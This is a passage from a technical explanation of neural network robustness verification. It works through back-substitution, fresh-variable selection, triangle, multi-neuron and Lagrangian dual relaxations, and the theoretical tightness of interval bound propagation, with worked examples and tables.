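The result is a single linear upper bound that holds for every permitted input. If each input coordinate can differ from a reference value by at most ε, the bound's largest value is its value at the reference point plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For a lower bound, the verifier swaps the roles of the two lines.

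*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with inputs x₀ and x₁ between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons receive x₀ + x₁ and x₀ − x₁, so both have inputs in [−2, 2]. The next neuron adds their outputs, and boxes give it the range [0, 4]. Back-substitution replaces the two ReLUs with their upper lines, (x₀ + x₁ + 2)/2 and (x₀ − x₁ + 2)/2. The x₁ terms cancel, leaving x₀ + 2, which is at most 3.

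Going further back can tighten a bound, even though each replacement of a ReLU by a line makes the formula looser, because the verifier eventually has to put numbers into the formula and the joint range of the inputs is known exactly. In this example, putting numbers in at the hidden layer would give 4, because that calculation allows both hidden neurons to receive 2 at once. Going back one more step before putting numbers in gives 3.

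The true maximum is 2. Each upper line touches its ReLU only when that neuron's input is −2 or 2. Wherever one line touches, the other is 1 too high, and the combined error is at least 1 for every network input. Zelazny and colleagues call such a bound detached. Their method, DeepMIP, uses a mixed-integer solver to find a lower limit on the error and subtracts it from the bound. Here this would lower the formula to x₀ + 1 and give the exact maximum, but it requires solving an additional optimization problem.

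The choice of lower line also affects the result. CROWN can use a different slope α for each neuron. A common rule, which DeepPoly also uses, sets α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the two lines. An older method, Fast-Lin, requires both lines to have the same slope, which makes it a special case of CROWN. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CROWN certified robustness to perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could.

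In the modified aircraft network, the unstable neuron has l = −1 and u = 5, so the rule gives the lower line x + y − 6. Subtracting this line from 2x + 3y gives the upper formula x + 2y + 6, which is at most 22. The upper line gives a lower bound of 11. Both bounds are exact. The affine form's upper bound is not exact because both of its lines have slope 5/6.

| Method | Output range of the modified aircraft network |
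|---|---|
| Boxes | [6, 27] |
| Symbolic intervals that replace unstable neurons with numbers | [6, 27] |
| Affine forms | [11, 22.83] |
| Back-substitution | [11, 22] |
| True range | [11, 22] |

Back-substitution can be looser than affine forms. For the difference of two identical neurons ReLU(x), the upper line of one minus the lower line of the other is (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α equal to 0 or 1, its maximum is 1, and the final interval is [−1, 1], the same as with boxes. With α equal to 1/2, the upper and lower lines are parallel, and the interval is [−1/2, 1/2], the same as with affine forms. An adaptive rule that chooses the line with the smallest area for each neuron can therefore still produce a loose final interval.

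The same approach extends to products, which transformers use to compare positions in a text. If q lies in [l, u] and k in [m, n], then (q − l)(k − m) and (q − l)(n − k) are both at least zero. Multiplying these out gives two linear bounds on the product:

- qk ≥ mq + lk − lm
- qk ≤ nq + lk − ln

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* describes how a verifier can replace q and k in these bounds with their formulas in the input. Suppose q = 2 + x and k = 2 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. Both factors lie in [1, 3], so interval arithmetic gives [1, 9] for the product. After the substitution, the linear bounds are 3 and 5 + 2x, which give [3, 7]. The product is 4 − x², and its true range is [3, 4]. The lower bound is exact because x cancels, but the upper bound is still loose.

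### The cost compared with IBP

IBP computes each layer's box from the previous layer's box alone. As *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (2019) notes, the number of matrix-vector products is therefore proportional to the number of layers. Back-substitution needs the interval of every unstable neuron before it can set the lines that bound that neuron's activation, so it usually makes a separate pass back to the input for each layer. A network with seven weight matrices requires 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 steps back through a layer, and one with twenty requires 190. Each step also multiplies a matrix by another matrix instead of by a vector, because the verifier bounds all the neurons in a layer together.

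*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) states that computing linear bounds takes the equivalent of O(d) network evaluations, where d is the number of inputs. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so linear bounds can take much more computation than IBP, which needs two forward passes. This may be acceptable for a single verification. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN took about one minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

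The difference matters more in training, which computes bounds repeatedly. For a small digit classifier, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds for one pass through the training data with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. A competing method based on linear relaxations took 2 minutes, even with random projections to reduce computation.

### Choosing neurons as fresh variables

A forward method can avoid the repeated passes by storing separate upper and lower lines for each ReLU as formulas in the inputs. This keeps some dependence on the inputs at unstable neurons, but the bound calculation can then treat an intermediate neuron as being at both ends of its range at once, which it cannot do with an input.

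Suppose n = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and the verifier bounds n with the lower formula 0 and the upper formula (x + 1)/2. Two neurons in the next layer compute n + 1 and n, so their difference is always 1. To bound the difference from above, the verifier subtracts the lower formula of n from the upper formula of n + 1 and gets (x + 1)/2 + 1, which can reach 2. The corresponding lower bound is 0. Both bounds are loose because the verifier uses the upper formula for n in one neuron and the lower formula in the other.

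A fresh variable prevents this. The verifier represents n by a new variable v, stores n's upper and lower formulas, and treats v as another input. The difference becomes v + 1 − v = 1. If v remains in a later formula, the verifier replaces it with the upper or lower formula, depending on the sign of v's coefficient. A fresh variable represents the neuron's whole value, unlike an error term in an affine form, which represents only the gap between the ReLU and a line.

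Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, study which neurons should receive fresh variables. They take the idea of fresh variables from NeuroDiff, a tool that compares two networks and assigns the variables to the earliest unstable neurons. Giving every unstable neuron a fresh variable is not a good solution, because each new variable replaces a formula and hides the older variables in it.

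Adding a second input y in [−1, 1] to the example shows this. With m = ReLU(n + y), the output m − n has a true maximum of 1. The input of m lies in [−1, 2], so its upper line is 2(n + y + 1)/3. If only n is replaced by a fresh variable v, the upper formula for the output is 2(v + y + 1)/3 − v. Two thirds of v cancels, leaving 2(y + 1)/3 − v/3, so the bound is 4/3.

If m also becomes a fresh variable w, the output is w − v, and no terms cancel. The verifier stores the formulas of w only in terms of the original inputs, to avoid a long chain of substitutions. It therefore combines the upper formula of w, which assumes a high value of n, with the lower formula of v, which is 0. The bound rises to 2, the same as with boxes.

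If every neuron in a layer is either unstable or always zero, and the verifier gives fresh variables to all the unstable ones, the formulas no longer refer to any earlier variables. Kern and colleagues prevent this by limiting fresh variables to a fraction λ of the neurons in a layer that are not always zero. This λ is unrelated to the slope of the affine form.

Within a layer, the method gives new variables to the unstable neurons with the widest numerical intervals. When a neuron's two formulas are far apart, using both at once adds more error, so a variable that can cancel is more useful. The method excludes the last hidden layer because its variables go straight into the output and cannot cancel later.

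In an experiment on one of the collision-avoidance networks, the total number of fresh variables was gradually increased. With no limit per layer, the first variables tightened the output bound, but adding too many made it much looser. With smaller values of λ, which limits the number per layer, the bound did not loosen in this way even with many variables.

Their complete verifier, DPNeurifyFV, combines the selection rule with repeated splitting of the input ranges. It splits the input whose range contributes most to the symbolic bounds of the unstable neurons. Shrinking the input set never widens a box, but it can change the slopes of the lines or the choice of fresh variables, which can loosen a later bound. DPNeurifyFV therefore keeps the bound from the larger set whenever it is tighter.

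Kern and colleagues tested four properties on each of 45 collision-avoidance networks, with a 60-second limit per task. They allowed at most 20 fresh variables and set λ to 1/2.

| Version of DPNeurifyFV | Tasks solved out of 180 | Total time for solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 178 | 52.73 s |
| NeuroDiff's rule for choosing fresh variables | 178 | 76.42 s |
| Without the new splitting rule | 177 | 345.75 s |
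| Without fresh variables | 169 | 1,390.86 s |

Fresh variables made the largest difference. Without them, the verifier solved nine fewer tasks and took about 26 times as long. The new selection rule reduced the time by 31% compared with NeuroDiff's but solved no additional tasks. These networks have only five inputs, which makes splitting the input ranges unusually effective, so the figures may not apply to image classifiers with hundreds of inputs.

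## Relaxing neurons and layers separately

Back-substitution has to choose the lines that bound each unstable ReLU before it is clear which ones will give the best final bound. A verifier can avoid this by solving a single linear program, which minimizes the margin over all values that satisfy the equation z = Wx + b for every layer and a few linear inequalities for every activation. Standard solvers can solve this program exactly.

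Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, show that Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepZ and DeepPoly are all fast, approximate ways of solving such a program. Given the same intervals for the neurons' inputs, none of them can give a tighter bound than solving the program exactly. The equations preserve the dependence of each neuron's input on the earlier layers, so any precision lost comes from relaxing the activations one at a time.

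### The triangle relaxation

Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, with l ≤ z ≤ u, and let v be its output. The graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). A convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Any convex set that contains the graph therefore also contains the segment from (l, 0) to (u, u) and everything it encloses. The result is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and its sides give three inequalities:

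- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
- v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third side is the upper line from back-substitution, which rises from 0 to u as z goes from l to u. No convex relaxation that relates v to z alone can be tighter. For an input in [−1, 1], the triangle has an area of 1/2, half that of the affine form's parallelogram.

For a given z, the triangle allows any v between the true output and the upper line. The gap is largest at z = 0, where it is u|l|/(u − l). This is 0.5 for the interval [−1, 1] and 1 for [−2, 2], so narrower intervals give a tighter relaxation. Solving further linear programs for the neurons of each layer in turn gives the tightest intervals this approach can provide. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 programs per image. At 10 seconds each, ten images would take about 11 days without parallel computing. Many verifiers use a faster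 method to compute the intervals instead.

Other activation functions have a similar relaxation. Its lower boundary is the greatest convex function that never exceeds the activation, and its upper boundary is the smallest concave function that never falls below it. The ReLU is convex, so it is its own lower boundary. For the smooth function tanh, the boundaries consist of two straight segments and parts of the curve. Salman and colleagues use the term "optimal layer-wise convex relaxation" for the program that uses these boundaries for every activation.

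The triangle relates v only to z. This discards two kinds of joint information:

- how v depends on the separate values that add up to z
- how the outputs of different neurons depend on each other

The triangle therefore gives the difference of two identical neurons ReLU(x) the range [−0.5, 0.5], the same range as affine forms. The program constrains their inputs to be equal, but at x = 0 it still allows one output to be 0.5 and the other 0.

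### The maximum of two numbers

A network can compute the larger of two numbers with a single ReLU, because max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y each range from 0 to 1, the true maximum of the output is 1. Let z = x − y, which lies in [−1, 1], and v = ReLU(z).

The box rule gives v the interval [0, 1]. Since y also lies in [0, 1], the upper bound on y + v is 1 + 1 = 2. No input reaches this bound, because y and v would both have to be 1, and v is 1 only when x = 1 and y = 0.

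**The triangle.** With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is v ≤ (z + 1)/2. Substituting z = x − y gives

y + v ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which is at most 1.5. The program reaches this value at x = y = 1, where it sets v to 0.5 although the true value is 0.

Since y ≥ 0, x − y is at most x, and since x is also nonnegative, v ≤ x. Similarly, since x ≤ 1, x − y is at most 1 − y, so v ≤ 1 − y, or equivalently y + v ≤ 1, which is exact.

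Averaging v ≤ x and v ≤ 1 − y gives v ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, the upper line of the triangle, so the triangle is weaker than the two constraints together. It gives the same bound, v ≤ 1/2, at the point (1/2, 1/2) and the corner (1, 1), because z is 0 at both. Any convex relaxation must allow v = 1/2 at (1/2, 1/2), because that point lies halfway between (1, 0), where v is 1, and (0, 1), where v is 0. The corner (1, 1) does not lie between any other points of the square, so a convex relaxation can require v to be 0 there, but only if it treats x and y as separate variables.

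### Constraining a neuron together with its inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives these joint constraints for any ReLU neuron whose inputs lie in a box. Let the neuron compute v = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). For each input xᵢ, let aᵢ be the end of its range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and cᵢ the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of the sum inside the ReLU when each xᵢ in I equals aᵢ and every other xᵢ equals cᵢ.

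Now choose a set I and one more input h such that ℓ(I) is at least zero but becomes negative if h also moves to its low end. Each such choice gives a valid upper bound:

v ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ) + ℓ(I)(x_h − a_h)/(c_h − a_h), where the sum runs over the inputs in I.

These bounds, together with v ≥ 0, v ≥ w·x + b and the input ranges, describe the tightest convex relaxation of the neuron over the box.

For x − y on the unit square, the low ends are x = 0 and y = 1. If I contains only x, the sum is 0 − 0 = 0, and moving y to its low end as well lowers the sum to −1. The formula then gives v ≤ x. If I contains only y, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, and the formula gives v ≤ 1 − y. These are the two inequalities from the example, and there are no others.

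The joint relaxation's advantage over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds m inputs and subtracts another m, each between 0 and 1, so the sum lies in [−m, m]. When all inputs are 1, the sum and the output are both 0. The joint relaxation allows only 0 at this point, but the triangle allows outputs up to m/2, which is 25 for a neuron with 100 inputs.

The number of inequalities can grow much faster. For a neuron with d nonzero weights, the largest possible number is ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ of the d inputs. This is 2 for two inputs and 1,260 for ten, but about 5 · 10³⁰ for a hundred. The verifier does not need to list them all, because it can quickly find the one that a proposed solution violates most:

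1. It computes how far each input is along the way from its low end to its high end, as a fraction.
2. It sorts the inputs by this fraction, smallest first.
3. It adds them to I in this order until the next one would make the sum negative. That input becomes h.

In the example, the triangle program's solution is x = y = 1 and v = 0.5. The fraction for y is 0 because y is at its low end, and the fraction for x is 1. The verifier adds y to I and finds that adding x would make the sum negative. This gives the inequality v ≤ 1 − y, which the solution violates because 1 − y = 0. The verifier adds the inequality to the program and solves the program again. Sorting n inputs takes about n log n steps, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a method that takes time proportional to n.

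They built two verifiers on this basis. OptC2V adds violated inequalities to a linear program, and FastC2V uses them to choose better lines for back-substitution. On a public set of benchmark networks, FastC2V outperformed even the exact solution of the triangle program. Both verifiers were competitive with methods that need more computation, and in several cases certified more images.

The relaxation still handles one neuron at a time. Its inequalities also have to hold for every combination of the neuron's inputs in their box, although in deeper layers those inputs depend on each other. For a neuron with only one input, the relaxation is the same as the triangle, so it does not help with the two identical neurons.

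### Constraining several neurons together

The maximum of x and y also equals x + ReLU(y − x). Let p = ReLU(x − y) and q = ReLU(y − x), and suppose a network computes the difference between the two formulas, (y + p) − (x + q). This difference is always zero, but boxes give it the range [−2, 2]. Even the tightest relaxation of each neuron separately gives [−1/2, 1/2]. For example, at x = y = 1/2 it lets p and q each take any value from 0 to 1/2, so p can be 1/2 while q is 0, or the reverse.

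The missing information is that p and q are never both positive, and that p − q = x − y. A multi-neuron relaxation can include this equation, and the bounds on the difference are then exactly 0. In general, such a relaxation adds inequalities that combine the inputs and outputs of several activations. To find a valid constant for an inequality, a verifier can consider every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, since every ReLU is linear within each combination. Here, p − q equals x − y in both cases, because it is (x − y) − 0 when x is larger and 0 − (y − x) when y is larger.

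Relaxing ReLUs jointly can take a lot of computation. A group of k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive states, and a layer of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Semidefinite relaxations, which rewrite each ReLU as a quadratic constraint, also capture interactions between neurons in a layer. Salman and colleagues note that these can be tighter or looser than the layer-wise relaxation, depending on the network.

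### Coupling only a few neurons

Shmuel and Katz (2026) observe in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that existing methods such as k-ReLU and PRIMA compute multi-neuron bounds for every activation, which may be too slow for larger networks. Their method, PMNR, computes these bounds for only two or three neurons at a time.

PMNR first runs DeepPoly to get an interval and a pair of lines for every neuron. If these bounds do not decide whether the property holds, PMNR scores each unstable neuron. It computes linear bounds on the network's output for each linear piece of the neuron's activation, then combines them. The neuron's score is the average width of the resulting output range. PMNR then selects the layer with the highest total score and the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it. Shmuel and Katz adapted this rule from branch and bound, where a verifier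 chooses which neuron to split into cases. Such rules are designed to find neurons whose separate relaxation is too loose, so the same neurons are good candidates for a joint constraint.

For each selected neuron, PMNR multiplies the input by the slope of the neuron's upper or lower line and subtracts the result from the output. It gives each difference a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, with at least two nonzero, and bounds the sum. For d neurons there are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 coefficient patterns, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. PMNR optimizes the constant in each inequality, repeats the optimization for every combination of linear pieces, and keeps the weakest result so that the inequality holds in every case.

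In the example with p and q, both upper lines have a slope of 1/2. With coefficients of 1 and −1, the sum is

(p − (x − y)/2) − (q − (y − x)/2) = p − q − (x − y).

The smallest valid upper bound on this sum is 0. Reversing the signs gives the opposite inequality, and the two inequalities together give the missing equation p − q = x − y.

PMNR then uses linear programs to tighten the intervals of all neurons. It repeats the procedure until the intervals stop improving or it reaches a limit (ten rounds in the experiments). Shmuel and Katz illustrate the method with a small network whose output should never be negative. DeepPoly gives an output range of [−0.15, 40.1], which doesn't prove this because the lower bound is slightly below zero. Eight inequalities on two neurons tighten the range to [0.1, 26.1]. Coupling neurons in both hidden layers gives the same range but takes twelve inequalities.

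They tested PMNR in Marabou, an exact verifier that splits a problem into cases when the initial bounds are not sufficient. Marabou used PMNR only for the initial bounds and DeepPoly after each split. They ran it on 344 robustness questions about classifiers of handwritten digits, with a limit of 235 minutes per question. A third version coupled consecutive unstable neurons throughout the network. The table gives how many questions each version answered and the mean time per answered question.

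| Activations in the network | Questions | DeepPoly only | PMNR | Nearly all neurons coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
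| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |
| All | 344 | 202 (751 s) | 301 (619 s) | 94 (4,622 s) |

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a constant instead of setting them to zero. PMNR answered 49% more questions than DeepPoly alone, and its mean time was 17% lower. But 65 of the 99 additional answers came from a single network, and on another there was no gain. The mean times are also hard to compare, because each version answered a different set of questions. PMNR's mean was higher on the network with 14 layers, possibly because it answered harder questions that DeepPoly could not answer in time. However, Shmuel and Katz found that PMNR slowed Marabou down on many easy questions, where the tighter bounds were unnecessary.

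The version that coupled nearly all neurons was usually too slow, but it answered every question about the network with products and softmax, seven more than PMNR did. Shmuel and Katz wrote that version themselves, and they did not compare PMNR with k-ReLU or PRIMA.

### Multipliers for the copies

Another approach starts from separate copies of a variable, as in the copying argument, and penalizes any difference between them. One example is minimizing 2x − x′, where x and x′ are copies of the same number between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0, because the expression equals x when the copies agree, but if they can vary independently, the minimum drops to −1, at x = 0 and x′ = 1.

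Now add the term λ(x′ − x), where λ is a fixed number called a multiplier. The expression becomes (2 − λ)x + (λ − 1)x′, and each copy can still be minimized separately:

- With λ = 0, the expression is 2x − x′ and the minimum is −1.
- With λ = 1/2, it is 1.5x − 0.5x′ and the minimum is −0.5.
- With any λ from 1 to 2, neither coefficient is negative, so the minimum is 0.
- With λ = 3, it is −x + 2x′ and the minimum is −1 again.

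The bound is exact when λ is between 1 and 2, because letting x and x′ differ then doesn't improve the objective. If λ is too small, making x′ larger than x can improve it, and if λ is too large, making x larger than x′ can.

Every multiplier, including a negative one, gives a valid bound, because the added term is zero when the copies are equal and the copying argument still applies. A poor choice of multiplier only makes the bound looser.

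Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, apply this technique, known as Lagrangian relaxation, to whole networks. Each layer gets its own variables for the inputs and outputs of its activations, and every equation that connects these variables gets a multiplier. With the multipliers fixed, the problem splits into small independent problems:

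- An activation's output appears only in a linear term, so the best value is one end of its interval.
- An activation's input z appears in a term of the form μz − λ·ReLU(z), where μ and λ are multipliers. Its optimum is at l, 0 or u, so the verifier only has to compare three values.
- The network's input appears in a linear term, which the verifier optimizes over the set of permitted inputs.

The verifier then adjusts the multipliers step by step to tighten the bound. Finding the best multipliers is a convex problem, and the bound is valid whenever the verifier stops. The method also works for non-convex input sets, such as all pictures that differ from the original in at most k pixels, as long as linear functions are easy to optimize over them.

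The maximum of two numbers, y + ReLU(x − y), shows what the multipliers do. To bound y + ReLU(z) from above, where z should equal x − y, the verifier adds μ(x − y − z) and maximizes the part with x and y separately from the part with z. For μ between 0 and 1, the first part is μx + (1 − μ)y, which is at most 1. The second is ReLU(z) − μz, whose maximum over [−1, 1] is the larger of μ and 1 − μ. The total bound is 2 at μ = 0, the same as with boxes, and 1.5 at μ = 1/2, the same as with the triangle. No other value of μ gives a bound below 1.5, so this method cannot reach the true maximum of 1.

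### Why the dual cannot beat the triangle

The problem of finding the best multipliers is called the dual problem. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, it is equivalent to the dual of the linear program with triangles. Salman and colleagues extend this to other activation functions. If both methods use the same intervals for the activations' inputs, the best bound from the dual equals the optimum of the optimal layer-wise convex relaxation. They assume that

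- the set of permitted inputs is convex
- no two activations in a layer share an input variable
- the upper and lower boundaries of each activation's relaxation have limited steepness on its interval

These conditions cover ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and polynomial activations. They also cover max pooling, which outputs the largest value in each group of neurons, if the groups do not overlap.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that replacing every activation with its tightest convex relaxation does not change the dual bound. In the example, the maximum of ReLU(z) − μz is the smallest constant c for which the line μz + c stays above the ReLU. The dual bound therefore depends on the activation only through the lines that lie above or below it. A line lies above the ReLU on an interval exactly when it lies above the upper side of the triangle, so the ReLU and the triangle give the same constant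 for every μ. With μ = 1/2, c is 1/2, and the line z/2 + 1/2 is the upper side of the triangle. For general activations, Salman and colleagues use the Fenchel–Moreau theorem from convex analysis. It implies that a function and its tightest convex lower bound have the same supporting lines.

The second part shows that the best dual bound equals the optimum of the convex relaxation. The usual proof requires a solution that satisfies every inequality strictly, which may not exist. For example, if a neuron's input is always −1 but the verifier's interval is [−1, 1], the only possible point is a corner of the triangle. Salman and colleagues instead use the limited steepness of the boundaries to show that small changes in the constraints change the optimum at most proportionally, which is enough for the proof.

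The condition on shared inputs is necessary. In the example with p and q, the two activations normally have separate input variables, x − y and y − x, and the dual gives the range [−1/2, 1/2]. If both instead use a single variable z = x − y, with p = ReLU(z) and q = ReLU(−z), the verifier optimizes them together. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, suitable multipliers give the exact range, 0. The convex relaxation with a separate triangle for each neuron still gives [−1/2, 1/2], so it is no longer equivalent to the dual.

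The dual still has practical advantages. Stopping the solver early leaves a valid bound, which may not be true for the original linear program. The dual also avoids writing out the relaxation of a smooth activation, which can be complicated. In tests on image classifiers with smooth activations, Dvijotham and colleagues obtained nearly tight bounds for changes of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

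By the theorem, faster solvers and better multipliers can only approach the optimum of the layer-wise relaxation, and Salman and colleagues found experimentally that even this optimum often left a large gap. To improve on it, a verifier has to tighten the intervals by other means, split unstable neurons into cases, or use joint constraints such as v ≤ 1 − y and p − q = x − y.

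## How much looseness theory predicts

The worked examples show that the box rule loses precision, but not how much it loses on a large network. The loss is hard to calculate for ReLU networks because computing their optimal box is intractable. Mao and colleagues therefore prove most of their results for deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices and no activation functions. A single matrix could compute the same function as such a network, but a verifier that processes the network layer by layer still loses precision, as in the aircraft example.

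### Two radius formulas

Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by the matrices W₁, W₂ and so on up to W_L, and let ε be the vector of input radii. The radii of the two output boxes are

- optimal box: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁|ε
- IBP box: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁|ε

Both boxes have the same centre, and biases shift them equally, so the radii contain the whole difference.

Each entry of the product W_L ⋯ W₂W₁ is the sum, over all paths from one input to one output, of the product of the weights along each path. Terms of opposite sign cancel in the first formula but not in the second.

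In a linear network where every layer uses the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the inputs x and y each range over [−ε, ε], the first hidden neurons are x + y and x − y, both with radius 2ε. The second layer's outputs are 2x and 2y, with a true radius of 2ε, but IBP adds the two hidden radii and gets 4ε. After four layers the outputs are 4x and 4y, so the true radius is 4ε, but the IBP radius doubles at every layer and reaches 16ε. Tightness falls from 1/2 after two layers to 1/4 after four. After ten layers the true radius is 32ε, the IBP radius is 1,024ε, and tightness is 1/32.

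IBP's radius of 4ε after two layers would require both hidden neurons to equal 2ε, which happens only when x = 2ε and y = 0, outside the permitted range. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes such values as individually feasible but not jointly realizable. To exclude some of them, the paper encloses each hidden layer in a polytope with additional bounds in the directions most important to the next weight matrix. In this example, bounds on the sum and difference of the hidden neurons would be enough, because these equal 2x and 2y.

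For a linear network, tightness also determines how large a perturbation IBP can certify. Suppose the margin is m at the reference input and its true radius is r times the size of the perturbation. The network is robust to every perturbation smaller than m/r. If the tightness of the margin is τ, the IBP radius is 1/τ times the true radius, so IBP can prove robustness only to perturbations smaller than τm/r. With a tightness of 1/4, for example, IBP certifies perturbations up to a quarter of the true limit.

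### When IBP is exact

IBP is exact for a linear network if no terms cancel. This holds whenever all weights are nonnegative, but Mao and colleagues note that this restriction significantly reduces a network's expressiveness and performance. They prove that a weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for two layers, namely that for every input and output, the nonzero terms of all paths between them have the same sign.

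For example, let the hidden neurons be h₁ = x − y and h₂ = 2x − 3y, and let the outputs be h₁ + h₂ = 3x − 4y and −h₁ − 2h₂ = −5x + 7y. Half of the eight weights are negative, yet IBP is exact. The hidden radii are 2ε and 5ε, so IBP gives output radii of 7ε and 12ε, which match the true ones. The aircraft network does not meet the condition, because x contributes 2 to the output through one hidden neuron and −1 through the other.

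The condition still restricts what the whole network can compute. If a hidden neuron has weights a and b from two inputs and weights c and d to two outputs, the four paths through it have the terms ac, bc, ad and bd. Their product is (abcd)², which is positive if no weight is zero. When IBP is exact, each term has the same sign as the matching entry of W₂W₁, so the product of those four entries is also positive, and any three of their signs determine the fourth.

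In a network with d inputs and d outputs, the signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 of the 100 signs, and only about one sign pattern in 2 · 10²⁴ is possible. Any two outputs must respond to every input in the same direction, or to every input in opposite directions. Among any three class scores, at least two must therefore rise and fall together, whichever single input changes.

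The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) breaks this rule because exactly one of its entries is negative. No two-layer network without zero weights can compute it and have exact IBP bounds. A network with zero weights can, for example if its first layer copies the inputs unchanged and its second applies the matrix. Only one path then joins each input to each output, so no terms can cancel. Additional layers usually make the condition stricter because the terms of more paths have to agree in sign.

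### Random weights and width

Before training, a network's weights are usually random numbers with mean zero. Positive and negative terms are then equally common and cancel a lot, which IBP ignores. Mao and colleagues calculate the effect for two layers of independent Gaussian weights. They define expected tightness as the average radius of the optimal box divided by the average radius of the IBP box.

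Consider one input and one output with n hidden neurons between them. Let Yₖ be the weight into hidden neuron k and Xₖ the weight out of it, all with variance 1.

1. IBP adds the absolute values of the n products XₖYₖ. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π), so the expected total is 2n/π.
2. The true radius depends on the absolute value of the sum of the products. If the Yₖ are fixed, this sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance Y₁² + … + Yₙ². Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times the square root of that variance.
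3. For large n, the square root of the variance averages about √n. The true radius is therefore about √(2n/π).
4. Dividing this by 2n/π gives a tightness of about √(π/(2n)).

The calculation resembles a random walk, in which the distance from the start grows like the square root of the number of steps. IBP instead adds up the lengths of all the steps. The exact formula is

τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)),

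where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Hidden neurons | Expected tightness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.056 |

With a hidden layer of width 500, the IBP box is on average about 18 times as wide as the optimal box. Quadrupling the hidden layer's width roughly halves tightness. The number of inputs has no effect, because both expected radii grow in proportion to it.

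Other weight distributions change the constant but keep the square root. If every weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the IBP total is exactly n, and expected tightness at a width of 500 is about 0.036. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a related result about the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the inputs. For a fixed depth and large width, its norm is the same for a broad class of random weights as for independent Gaussian ones, and the class includes some weakly correlated Gaussian weights. This suggests that the true sensitivity depends little on the exact distribution. The IBP radius does depend on the distribution, because it grows with the average absolute weight.

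Rescaling the weights cannot improve tightness, since it multiplies both radii by the same factor. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) uses the word "tightness" for the width of the IBP box. It shows that this width grows rapidly with depth in an untrained convolutional network, and it proposes smaller starting weights, which keep the width constant. With these weights, however, the range of outputs the network can actually produce shrinks from layer to layer. When Mao and colleagues used this initialization, the loss computed from IBP bounds hardly changed as they made networks wider, although tightness fell.

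### Depth

For deeper networks, Mao and colleagues group the layers into consecutive pairs. On average, each pair loses at least as much tightness as a two-layer network of the same width. If n is the smallest hidden width, the expected tightness of L layers is therefore at most τ(n) to the power ⌊L/2⌋ (L/2 rounded down), so it falls at least exponentially with depth.

This bound ignores cancellation between one pair and the next. Repeating step 2 of the derivation for every layer gives the exact value. When a Gaussian matrix multiplies a fixed vector, the average length of the result depends on the vector's length but not its direction. The expected true radius and the expected IBP radius are therefore both products with one factor per layer. Their ratio is τ(n₁) · τ(n₂) ⋯ τ(n_{L−1}), with one factor for each hidden layer. For hidden layers of 500 neurons, the two results are as follows.

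| Weight matrices | Upper bound from pairs | Exact expected tightness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.00018 |
| 7 | 0.00018 | 0.00000003 |

With seven matrices, the average IBP radius is more than 30 million times the average true radius.

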